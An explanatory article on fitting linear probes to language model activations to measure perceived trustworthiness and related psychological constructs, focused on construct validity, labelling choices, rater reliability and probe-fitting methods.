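# Linear probes for trust and other psychological constructs in language models

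## What a psychological construct is and what a linear probe measures

Linear probing is a method for finding out what information the internal states of a neural network contain. Researchers run texts through a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, and record the numbers the model computes along the way. They then fit a simple classifier, the linear probe, to predict each text's label from those numbers alone. The label might be whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a film review is favourable. More recently, researchers have applied the method to psychological labels such as emotion, personality and trustworthiness. These are harder to assign than grammatical tense because someone has to judge, for example, how trustworthy a product review is, and that judgement depends on what they take trustworthiness to be.

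### Constructs and their measures

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety and intelligence are constructs, and a questionnaire score or a teacher's opinion is a measure (or indicator) of one. Even in simple cases, a measure may not match its construct. If a theorist thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues, the hours since an animal last ate are not equivalent to its hunger, because they don't account for how much energy it has used.

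A psychological construct usually has no single measure that can settle every dispute about it. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a standard test figure are compulsively rigid, and checks the dot-counting against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one patient as rigid who counted no dots. When asked why, he recalls that the patient, who was otherwise easy-going, leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl remark that straightening blotters may be no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots. The psychiatrist's rating was meant to be the standard, but it is also an imperfect measure, and so is a human rating of trustworthiness.

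Cronbach and Meehl replace a single standard with a pattern of results. In their example, a "test X" correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) This correlation needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating, but it does if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, since it might just as well measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that test X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful shocks and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The negligible correlations are as important as the high ones because they make it hard to maintain that the test measures ambition.

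Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named the two kinds of evidence. A measure has convergent validity to the extent that it agrees with independent methods of measuring the same construct. It has discriminant validity to the extent that it does not correlate with measures of different constructs, so a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests it was supposed to differ from. They also insisted that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. Their evidence includes a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of honesty correlated .74 with the same classmates' ratings of courtesy, but only .12 with honesty scores from a word-association test. Most of the .74 correlation came from the rating method, but someone who had only the ratings might have taken it as a finding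 about character.

### Trust, trustworthiness and appraisal

Most of the work below relies on a definition of trust from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other. Vulnerability distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees do not trust that boss with bad news. An employee may also cooperate with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for cheating.

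Trustworthiness belongs to the other side of the relation, the party on the receiving end of trust. Mayer and colleagues trace it to three factors:

- Ability is skill within a specific domain. People may trust a gifted analyst with the figures and not with a call to an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do good to the one who trusts, apart from any profit motive.
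- Integrity is adherence to a set of principles that the one who trusts finds acceptable.

The factors can vary separately. A mentor may be able and honest but have no particular attachment to a protégé, who will then hesitate to admit a mistake. Each factor is a matter of degree, and so is the overall judgement, perceived trustworthiness. That judgement contributes to trust, as does the judge's general propensity to trust others, but it is not the same as trust. A person can find a stranger trustworthy without risking anything on that judgement, which is roughly what someone does when rating the trustworthiness of an online review on a five-point scale.

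Ability, benevolence and integrity are separable in principle but hard to separate in data. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) pooled 132 independent samples. After statistical correction, ability correlated .67 with trust, benevolence .63 and integrity .62. The three factors correlated with one another just as strongly, at .62 to .68. Each factor still predicted trust independently in a single model that also included the propensity to trust (with weights of .39, .26 and .15), so the distinctions are real. But an instrument built to measure benevolence will also track integrity fairly well. Discriminant evidence is therefore hardest to get for constructs that are closely related in theory.

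With language models, it can be unclear who is doing the trusting. *TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) applies Mayer's definition to the model itself. The AI assistant is the trusting party, the user is the trusted one, and the assistant accepts vulnerability when it acts on a claim that it cannot check. Trust in this sense is a decision, but a model might also represent how trustworthy a text would seem to a human reader without deciding to rely on the text. In that case the construct is still a human judgement, and only the instrument that measures it is new.

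Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that a theory of human abilities applies to a language model only if the relations it describes carry over to a very different kind of system, which he calls "a non-trivial assumption". He would still start from the human theory, so that words such as "reasoning" keep their usual meaning. His objection is strongest when researchers credit the model with trust of its own, and weaker when they ask only whether its internal states track what human readers think. Even then, the measure can capture something other than what they intended. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined statistical models that extract general "capabilities" from language models' scores on many tests, and found that these were often stand-ins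 for model size.

Emotion research adds another set of constructs, called cognitive appraisals. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of a situation along a dimension that matters to them. *The PEACE-Reviews dataset* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2023) gives the example of Andy, a restaurant guest whose server is polite to everyone except him. Andy finds the rudeness unexpected, holds the server responsible for it and considers it unfair. According to appraisal theory, this combination makes him angry. *Supplementary Online Materials for Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) sorts several dozen such dimensions into families. Accountability concerns whether oneself, another person or circumstances caused the situation. Control concerns who can influence it from now on. Certainty is the sense of understanding what is happening or about to happen, and goal relevance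 is whether anything is at stake. Fairness falls under judgements about norms.

The meta-analysis *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) combined 2,634 effect sizes from 309 studies. Of the links that theorists had predicted between a particular appraisal and a particular emotion, 75% were statistically significant, with a mean correlation of .33. This is good support for the theory, but a typical appraisal accounts for about a ninth of the variation in a typical emotion, so a label for one is a poor substitute for a label for the other.

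### The parts of a transformer

A probe reads the internal states of a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts), has 32 layers and uses vectors with 4,096 entries.

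Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward unit, also known as the MLP. Attention heads move information between tokens. For every token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from them. In "the refund never came", a head might carry information about "refund" to the position of "came". Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each layer, or 1,024 altogether. After the attention heads, the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

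Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer that receives the vector h computes

h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. Because attention heads draw only on the current token and earlier ones, the final token is the only position whose vector can contain information from the whole text.

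An activation is the vector a model computes at one point in the network, for a given layer and token. In Llama 3.1 8B, researchers can record the residual stream, which has 4,096 numbers, or the output of a single attention head, which has 128.

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token over a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on examples of requests and good answers, often with human preferences as a guide. It responds to a question, where a base model may simply continue the text with more questions. Papers on fine-tuning (additional training for a particular purpose) sometimes use "base" more loosely, for whatever model the researchers started from, which may itself be instruction-tuned.

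LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to fine-tune a model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the numbers in a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that for an input x the model computes Wx + BAx, with a fixed scaling factor on the second term. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B with a rank of 8 together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The activations still change, because the added term affects every later computation.

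### The probe and its score

A linear probe computes one number from an activation h:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a vector with as many entries as h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The probe assigns one label if the score s is above zero and the other label if it is not. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that the scores match known labels on training examples, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Logistic regression, the usual choice, turns the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

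Two-dimensional activations are enough to show how this works. Take w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and six invented reviews that human readers have labelled as high or low in trustworthiness:

| Review | Activation h | Score s | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.5 | high |
| B | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.1 | low |
| C | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.3 | high |
| D | (0.4, 0.7) | −0.4 | high |
| E | (0.3, 0.9) | −0.8 | low |
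| F | (0.1, 0.9) | −1.2 | low |

For review A, the score is 2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82 for "high". The vector w is a direction in the plane, and the score rises as an activation moves along it. Moving an activation at right angles to w, however far, doesn't change the score. For example, adding (1, 2) to review A's activation takes it to (2.2, 2.4), and the score is still 1.5. A probe therefore measures only how far an activation lies along w.

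Accuracy is the share of correct labels. The probe labels A, B and C as high, which is wrong for B, and it misses D, so its accuracy is 4 out of 6, or 67%.

F1 combines precision, the share of the probe's "high" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of truly high reviews that it finds: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Both are 2/3 here, so F1 is 0.67. A rule that ignores the activations and labels every review "high" also has an F1 of 0.67, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, but its accuracy is only 50%. The macro F1, which averages the F1 for "high" and the F1 for "low", is 0.67 for the probe and 0.33 for the rule.

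AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. In the table, the high review outscores the low one in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Lowering b to −1.5 reduces every score by 1 and cuts the accuracy to 50%, but the AUC stays at 0.78 because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a probe has a decent AUC but poor accuracy, the problem may be a badly placed cut-off rather than the direction.

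These figures are evidence of decodability only when computed on examples not used to fit the probe. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a probe with that many weights can fit almost any labels on a small training set, including random ones.

### From a score to a claim about the model

The use of linear probes is based on the linear representation hypothesis, a conjecture that language models represent many concepts as directions in activation space, so that how far an activation lies along a direction corresponds to how strongly the concept is present. If the hypothesis is true of trustworthiness, a probe should be able to measure the concept with a weighted sum of activations, and adding the direction to the activations should change the model's output accordingly.

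The hypothesis could be false for any given concept. Suppose a model represented high trustworthiness with the activations (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and low trustworthiness with (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The activations would fully encode trustworthiness, but no straight line separates the two groups, so no linear probe could label all four points correctly. Poor accuracy from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

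A probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence that a model represents trust than it may seem. It shows that some direction in the model's activations separates the texts people labelled high from those they labelled low. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate with sweating palms. The correlation shows that the test predicts sweating, but leaves open what the test measures. Similarly, if the trustworthy reviews in a collection are also longer, a probe that tracks length will predict the trust labels well.

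The further evidence needed to show that a probe measures a construct depends on one's view of validity. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs, so probe scores for trustworthiness should relate to fairness or certainty as psychological theory predicts. Freiesleben contrasts this with Borsboom's causal account, which requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Claims such as "the model has a representation of trust" tacitly rely on this stricter account. Freiesleben doubts that research on the internals of language models has yet met the causal standard for high-level constructs, since the clearest successes concern narrow things such as a single landmark or the addition of numbers.

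In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) examined three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They ran 1,400 autobiographical narratives about products and services through each model and used readers' ratings of trustworthiness as labels. They investigated where in the layers and heads the models distinguish high-trust from low-trust narratives, how well a probe can decode the difference and how fine-tuning affects it, and how trustworthiness relates to appraisals, emotions and intentions inside the models.

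Can perceived trustworthiness be decoded from a model's activations, and if so, from which layers and heads? Does fine-tuning move it to different layers and heads, or only make it easier to decode where it already was? And what does successful decoding prove about the model, as opposed to the reviews and the people who rated them?

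## Whose trust is measured: turning a construct into labelled text

A probe can only find what its labels distinguish. Before recording any activations, researchers have to decide whose trust the labels describe, who assigns the labels, and on what scale. Studies of language models have made these choices in very different ways while all calling the construct "trust".

### Four meanings of trust

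A single conversation can involve four different things that could be called trust, and any one of them could change while the others stay the same. Suppose a user pastes a car owner's review into a chat, says it is genuine, and asks an assistant for a summary. The owner writes that she trusted her mechanic for ten years, until he charged her for a part he had never fitted. She no longer trusts the mechanic, but a reader may find her review entirely believable. The assistant may or may not rely on the user's assurance that the review is genuine. Its summary may also get the price wrong, in which case nobody should trust the assistant with figures.

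Yeo and colleagues studied the reader's judgement of the author. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) studied trust between two characters, using one-line stories that GPT-4o wrote about a software engineer called Katherine and her colleague Alice. The conversation pairs in TRUSTMI concern the assistant's reliance on its user.

Trustworthiness can also mean the reliability of the model itself. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, fitted linear probes to 360 snapshots of a seven-billion-parameter model taken during its training. The probes covered reliability, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness, but their labels describe sentences, not the model's behaviour. The toxicity probe has to separate toxic statements from harmless ones. For robustness, the researchers changed the case of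 5% of the letters in a set of sentences, and the probe has to tell the altered sentences from the originals. A probe can succeed at either task even if the model produces toxic text or handles altered sentences badly.

A probe for one kind of trust is not evidence about another kind. A probe that predicts how credible people find a review doesn't show whether the assistant would act on an unverified claim from its user. The model may have learned from its training text what people find credible, while instructions to be helpful determine how it treats users.

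In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. Even two measures of the same party's trust can disagree. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026) tried to build trust between pairs of chatbots, for instance through small talk, and then measured one chatbot's trust in the other with a psychological questionnaire, investment games and attempts at persuasion. Correlations between the questionnaire results and the other two measures ranged from small to strongly negative. Asking a model whether it trusts someone may therefore be a poor way to label its trust.

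### Whose personality, and whose emotion

Personality and emotion need the same distinctions. A probe for anger might detect the anger of a character in a story, the user's anger, or some state of the model's own. A model can identify a grieving writer without being in any state that resembles grief, and it can portray a neurotic character even though its usual answers are calm.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, set out to measure the model's own traits. They used the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Questionnaires give unstable results for language models because small changes of wording can shift the scores. Ma and colleagues therefore turned to the activations, and their procedure for a trait such as extraversion has four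 steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions under a prompt that promotes the trait, a prompt that suppresses it and a neutral prompt.
2. A second model acts as judge and scores the promoted and suppressed answers from 0 to 100. The averages, s₊ and s₋, serve as the ends of a scale.
3. The researchers average the activations under each prompt to get h₊, h₋ and h₀. The difference v = h₊ − h₋ is the persona vector.
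4. They compute how far the neutral activations lie along that vector, c = (h₀ − h₋)·v / (v·v), limit c to the range from 0 to 1, and report the score s₋ + c(s₊ − s₋).

If the judge scores the extraverted answers 85 and the introverted ones 15, and the neutral activations lie 60% of the way along the vector from introverted to extraverted, the model's extraversion score is 15 + 0.6 × 70 = 57.

Ma and colleagues found these scores much more stable than questionnaire scores when they varied the questionnaires and role-play instructions. Stability is necessary for validity, but it does not establish that the score measures a disposition. The researchers criticise questionnaires for confusing a performed persona with an intrinsic one, yet both ends of their own scale are prompted performances. The calculation also assumes that the judged trait rises evenly along the line between them. Their method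 does not include judging the neutral answers directly, which would provide a check on the interpolated result. The score describes the model's default manner of answering, not whether the model can recognise extraversion in a user or a character.

### Who wrote and who rated PEACE-Reviews

The 1,400 texts that Yeo and colleagues used come from PEACE-Reviews and differ somewhat from ordinary reviews. In March 2023, Yeo and Jaidka recruited 700 people in the United States who had recently bought an expensive product or service. Each participant described one good experience and one bad one. In a pilot with 18 people, those who wrote a review as if for publication averaged 62 words and tended to describe the product. Those who answered a series of questions averaged 150 words and explained their reactions in more detail.

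The main study therefore used six questions, such as whether the product was consistent with what the writer had wanted and whether everything had turned out as expected. Yeo and Jaidka joined each set of answers into a single text, averaging 190 tokens. The resulting texts are rich in appraisals, but a set of answers may seem trustworthy for different reasons than an Amazon review does.

The writers rated their own experience on 20 appraisals and eight emotions, and said whether they intended to buy the product again or recommend it. Disappointment was the dominant emotion in 32.2% of the texts, followed by joy (19.2%), regret (14.4%) and gratitude (11.3%). Anger, disgust and surprise together made up 8.5%.

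The trustworthiness ratings came later and from different people. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Understanding Annotator Perception*, recruited and trained 365 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two workers rated each text's trustworthiness and helpfulness and estimated the writer's appraisals, emotions and intentions. The researchers averaged the two ratings on each variable.

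The readers' estimates matched the writers' own reports moderately at best. The correlation was .47 for behavioural intentions, medium to large for pleasantness and fairness, and lowest for whether circumstances were responsible. A study that relates perceived trustworthiness to author-reported fairness is therefore relating a reader's opinion of the writer to the writer's opinion of something else, such as a garage.

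Other data sets show a similar gap. *CAREBench* (2026) contains 1,000 stories labelled by their writers, and five outside readers also labelled 500 of them. The readers assigned fewer emotions overall and rated the negative ones as slightly weaker. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) argues that outside labels have inherent limits when the target is a writer's private state, but accepts them for tasks that benefit from several people's perceptions, such as detecting toxic language. Perceived trustworthiness is itself a perception, so readers are the right people to label it, although two per text is a small panel.

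### From five points to two

Yeo and colleagues reduced every variable to two classes. Ratings below 3 became "low", and ratings of 3 and above became "high". On a five-point scale, "high" therefore means neutral or above. If they applied the cut to the averages, the high class would also include reviews on which the two readers strongly disagreed. A review rated 1 and 5 would average 3 and count as high, as would one that both readers rated 3, but a review rated 2 and 3 would average 2.5 and count as low. Of the 25 possible pairs of ratings, 15 would fall in the high class.

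Yeo and colleagues don't state how many reviews fell into each class, but they report an F1 for each class and a weighted F1, in which each class counts in proportion to its size. For all three models, these figures imply that about 55% of the test reviews were in the high class. Calling every review "high" would therefore be right about 55% of the time and give an F1 of about 0.71 for that class.

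The classes are much less balanced for some of the appraisals. In Yeo and Jaidka's original three-way split, only 16.3% of the texts were low in certainty, while 59.8% were low in control by circumstances. If the two-way cut falls at the upper edge of their low class, calling every text "high" would give an F1 of 0.91 for certainty and 0.57 for control by circumstances. Two constructs could therefore have very different F1 scores even if the model represents them equally well.

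The position of the cut is uncertain for the author-reported variables. Yeo and colleagues say all the original scales have five points, but the dataset paper gives seven for the writers' appraisals and emotions. On a seven-point scale, 3 is below the midpoint, so a cut there would put mildly negative ratings in the high class. Yeo and colleagues may have rescaled the ratings first. They may also have used the readers' estimates of the same appraisals, which would change what a comparison with trustworthiness means.

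### How rater disagreement limits accuracy

Yeo and Jaidka calculated how well the two readers agreed but did not publish the figure. The nearest comparison is *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), in which outside raters judged trust and other qualities in dialogues with a system that recommends products. The reliability of a single rater's trust score was 0.26, where 1 is perfect consistency. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.24.

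Averaging helps. The standard formula (Spearman–Brown) for the reliability of an average of k raters, each with reliability r, is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.26 and two raters, this comes to 0.41. Now imagine a perfect probe, one that always recovers the verdict a very large panel of readers would reach. If ratings follow a bell curve and the cut is in the middle, the probe will match the two-reader label with probability

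1/2 + arcsin(√0.41)/π ≈ 0.72

(with the arcsine in radians). Even this ideal probe would disagree with the labels on 28% of the reviews, because those labels would be wrong. With a single-rater reliability of 0.5, the ceiling would be 80%. These figures are rough, and the value of 0.26 comes from another task. Still, readers need the agreement figure to interpret a probe's accuracy, because 65% is poor if the maximum is 100% but fairly good if it is 72%.

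Some indirect evidence suggests that the readers' labels are noisy. When Yeo and Jaidka trained BERT, a small language model, to sort the texts into three classes, it reached an F1 of 0.74 for the writers' own ratings of pleasantness but only 0.56 for the readers' ratings. One might expect the readers' ratings to be easier to predict, since they were based only on the text.

Some disagreement between raters, however, reflects stable differences in how they judge. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) collected an average of 3.7 ratings per appraisal for each of 270 emotional scenarios. Agreement was modest, with a reliability of 0.44 for the averaged ratings. But individual differences in how people appraised one half of their scenarios recurred in the other half, with a correlation of 0.66. Trust probably works the same way, because some people are generally more trusting than others. With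 two readers per review, a text can end up in the high class partly because both of its readers happened to be trusting. A probe cannot predict that effect from the text, and predicting it should not be a goal when studying perceived trustworthiness in general.

### crowd-enVENT and the agreement filter

Much of the comparable work on emotion uses crowd-enVENT, a set of short event descriptions that Troiano and colleagues gathered from crowd workers. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, describe it as 6,800 vignettes whose writers chose one of 13 emotion options and rated 23 appraisals. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) counts 6,600 descriptions and 21 appraisals, and adds that five readers each re-rated a subset of 1,200. Crowd-enVENT is several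 times larger than PEACE-Reviews, and a bigger panel of readers rated part of it.

One of the 13 options is "trust", which here means an emotion the writer felt during the event rather than a reader's opinion of the writer. For example, someone who describes trusting a swindler felt trust, whether or not readers believe the story.

Tak and colleagues asked each model to name the emotion in a vignette and kept only the examples where the model's answer matched the writer's label. This left at least 2,700 vignettes per model, and the smallest set was about 40% of the total. They did this because emotion labels are subjective and they wanted to study how a model arrives at an answer when it performs reliably. The filter suits that purpose, but it also removes many mislabelled and ambiguous texts, which raises the highest achievable accuracy.

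But this filtering makes the writer's emotion and the model's forthcoming answer identical in every remaining example, so a probe that predicts one necessarily predicts the other. High accuracy could mean that the activations represent what the writer felt, or only the word the model is about to produce. The discarded examples could separate these possibilities. For instance, if the writer reported guilt and the model answered "sadness", one could check which of the two the probe predicts. The filter also selects different texts for different models and favours emotions that a model names easily. The resulting accuracies therefore don't estimate how well models represent emotion in ordinary text, and they can't be compared directly with results from PEACE-Reviews, where Yeo and colleagues did not select texts by whether the model agreed.

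### Natural texts and machine-written pairs

Texts about real experiences have the advantage that their writers meant them. But they also differ in length, subject, fluency and many other ways, any of which may correlate with the label. *Too Categorical to be Human* points out that when participants rate recalled events, each rates a different memory, so differences between people can't be separated from differences between situations. As a compromise, the researchers started with human accounts from an older study, used GPT-4o to expand the collection, and had two people check each scenario. They then edited the remaining scenarios by hand before several participants rated each one.

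Contrast pairs give researchers more control. A researcher can ask a model for two stories that share a setting and differ only in whether one character trusts the other, and can produce hundreds of such pairs with little effort. The labels come from the prompts, so there are no raters to disagree about them. But a story requested as an example of trust may portray reliability or kindness instead. It will also reflect how the model tends to depict trust, which is likely to be more explicit and stereotyped than what people write about everyday events such as car repairs. A probe could separate such pairs perfectly by detecting stock phrases.

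The two kinds of text have different flaws, so each can be used to check results from the other. If a probe fitted to synthetic pairs also predicts human ratings of real reviews, it is unlikely to rely only on patterns specific to the model that wrote the pairs. Likewise, a probe fitted to reviews is less likely to have learned only which products people complain about if it also works on the synthetic pairs.

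### The Proxy Presumption

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that research of this kind often takes a convenient quantity computed from text, such as the similarity between two vectors, and calls it "novelty" or "bias" without showing that it measures that construct. They describe a text as produced by a construct c and nuisance attributes z, such as topic, style and length. The vector a model computes for the text will generally reflect both.

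Their central result concerns models that learn from text without labels. Suppose c and z are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Rotating the axes, by replacing c and z with (c + z)/√2 and (c − z)/√2, and adjusting the rest of the model to match gives exactly the same distribution of texts. It is therefore impossible to tell from the texts alone which axes are the original ones, and an axis that a researcher takes for trustworthiness could be an equal mixture of trustworthiness and length.

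Even when c and z are neatly separated, a shared topic can give two texts a high similarity score although they are opposites on the construct. If one text has c = 1, the other has c = −1, and both have z = 3 for their shared topic, their cosine similarity is (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

The proof does not apply directly to a linear probe, because a probe is trained on labels, and these do single out one direction over others. But that direction is the one that best predicts the labels in the sample, so it also picks up any nuisance attribute that correlates with them there. Li and colleagues make this point about correlation in general. For example, a toxicity score may agree well with human labels because the raters and the classifier both mistake African American dialect for toxicity.

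They also coded 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose measures of social constructs. Eleven gave rigorous evidence of reliability, but only one did so for convergent validity and none for discriminant validity. The sample is small and the categories are coarse (yes, partial or no), but the pattern is plausible because reliability is the easiest of the three to test.

Their worked example shows how hard the remedy is. They built a score for gratitude from sentence vectors on a standard set of comments with emotion labels, and eight variants of the procedure gave AUCs between 0.94 and 0.97. When they tried to predict a gratitude score from nuisance attributes, length and style explained 2.5% of its variance, and a set of topic features explained 77.6%. The nuisance attributes alone predicted the human gratitude labels with an AUC of 0.966, and adding the score raised this to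 0.983.

The topic features overlap with gratitude itself, because they were computed from the words in each comment, and the highest-scoring comments include "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!". Treating those words as a nuisance discards part of the construct, which is a reason not to conclude that the score mostly measures topic. But the words aren't the same as gratitude, since a sarcastic "thank you" to someone ungrateful also scored as grateful. Researchers therefore have to decide what belongs in z on theoretical grounds, not statistical ones, and the decision is harder for trustworthiness than for gratitude. A reviewer who admits a product's good points before complaining changes the tone of the review, which looks like a nuisance, but also gives readers a reason to believe in the reviewer's integrity.

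## Extracting activations and fitting the probe

With labelled texts in hand, researchers still have to turn each text into a vector and fit a probe to the vectors. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Wrap each text in a prompt and run it through the frozen model.
2. Record activations at one or more sites in each layer.
3. Pick the activation of one token, or pool several tokens into a single vector.
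4. Standardise the vectors.
5. Fit the probe on some of the texts.
6. Test it on the rest.

Yeo and colleagues recorded the output of every attention head at the last token of the prompt and fitted one logistic regression per head, which gave 1,024 probes for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the probes on 1,120 of the 1,400 reviews (80%) and tested them on the other 280.

### Where to record

Researchers can record activations at four main sites in each layer. The smallest is the output of a single attention head. The second is the attention output, which the layer computes by concatenating its head outputs and multiplying the result by an output matrix. The third is the feed-forward output. The fourth is the residual stream, which researchers can record after the layer adds either the attention output or the feed-forward output to it.

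A probe on one head detects information that head has brought to the current token, while a probe on the residual stream can detect information added by any layer so far. High accuracy at layer 20 of the residual stream may therefore be due to something that layer 5 added and later layers left in place. Yeo and colleagues used the head outputs before the output matrix mixes them, then repeated the analysis on the residual stream and found trustworthiness at least as easy to decode there.

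However, a probe on Llama's residual stream can overfit more easily than a probe on one head, because it has 4,096 weights rather than 128 and only 1,120 training reviews. Its result therefore depends much more on how the fitting procedure constrains the weights.

### Choosing or pooling tokens

A review of 190 tokens produces 190 vectors at every site, but the probe takes only one as input. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) sorts the ways of getting that vector into fixed positions (such as the last token), positions tied to the content (such as the end of a person's name), and rules that combine several positions.

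Researchers often probe the last token because it is the only position that can draw on the whole text. Tak and colleagues found that the emotion signal in Llama 3.2 1B grew steadily over the final five tokens. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, tokens at the end of the user's turn predicted the model's preferences between tasks better than an average over the words of the task. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) predicted the dates of news headlines better from a full stop added after the headline than from its last word.

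Mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens. It treats the text evenly but dilutes local cues: a telling phrase of 5 tokens makes up less than 3% of a 190-token average. Max pooling takes the largest value of each entry across the tokens, which preserves brief signals but also outliers. Learned attention pooling fits the weights of the average together with the probe. In its simplest form, with h_t as the activation at token t, it computes

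a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

score = Σ_t a_t (w·h_t) + b

and learns both q and w. Tokens whose activations lie far along q count for more. Because the weights a_t depend on the activations, the score is no longer strictly linear in them.

The evidence doesn't favour one pooling rule for all purposes. In tests by the research group EleutherAI on two small Gemma models, mean pooling beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. An attention probe with eight sets of weights mostly outperformed mean pooling but was not clearly better than the last token on the second collection.

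*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, including hedging and toxicity, in three models. The best rule had a mean AUC of 0.780, against 0.764 for the last token. Six concepts were easy under every rule, and the advantage was between 0.04 and 0.11 on six others of medium difficulty. But Agarwal cut most of the passages to windows of 300 to 500 tokens, so the last token may have been an arbitrary word, unlike the last token of a prompt that ends with a question.

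In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) probed four models for environmental, social and governance (ESG) content, using 2,000 sentences per topic from company reports and news. The last token worked best for environmental content and max pooling worked best for social and governance content, by small margins. For social content in Qwen 3 8B, max pooling reached 92.2% and the last token reached 90.3%.

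Pooling mattered more when they measured how much of a text concerned the topic. They built ten-sentence paragraphs with varying numbers of relevant sentences. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the number of relevant sentences was 0.82 to 0.93 with mean pooling, depending on the model and topic, and 0.61 to 0.89 with the pooling rule that had classified single sentences best. Trustworthiness is also a matter of degree, so the pooling rule that best separates high from low trustworthiness may not be the best one for measuring degrees of it.

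### Three ways to fit a direction

The entries of an activation can differ widely in scale, so researchers usually standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They compute both from the training texts alone to keep information about the test texts out of the probe.

Regularised logistic regression then chooses w and b to minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

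where yᵢ is 1 for a high-trust review and 0 for a low-trust one, and pᵢ is the probability of "high" that the logistic formula gives for the score w·hᵢ + b. The first part punishes confident mistakes. A high-trust review costs 0.69 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The second part is the sum of the squared weights times a constant λ, and it discourages the large weights that a probe needs to fit noise. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses λ = 10 on standardised activations.

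Ridge regression suits graded ratings. It minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ can be any number. If the activations and ratings both have a mean of zero, b drops out and the solution is

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

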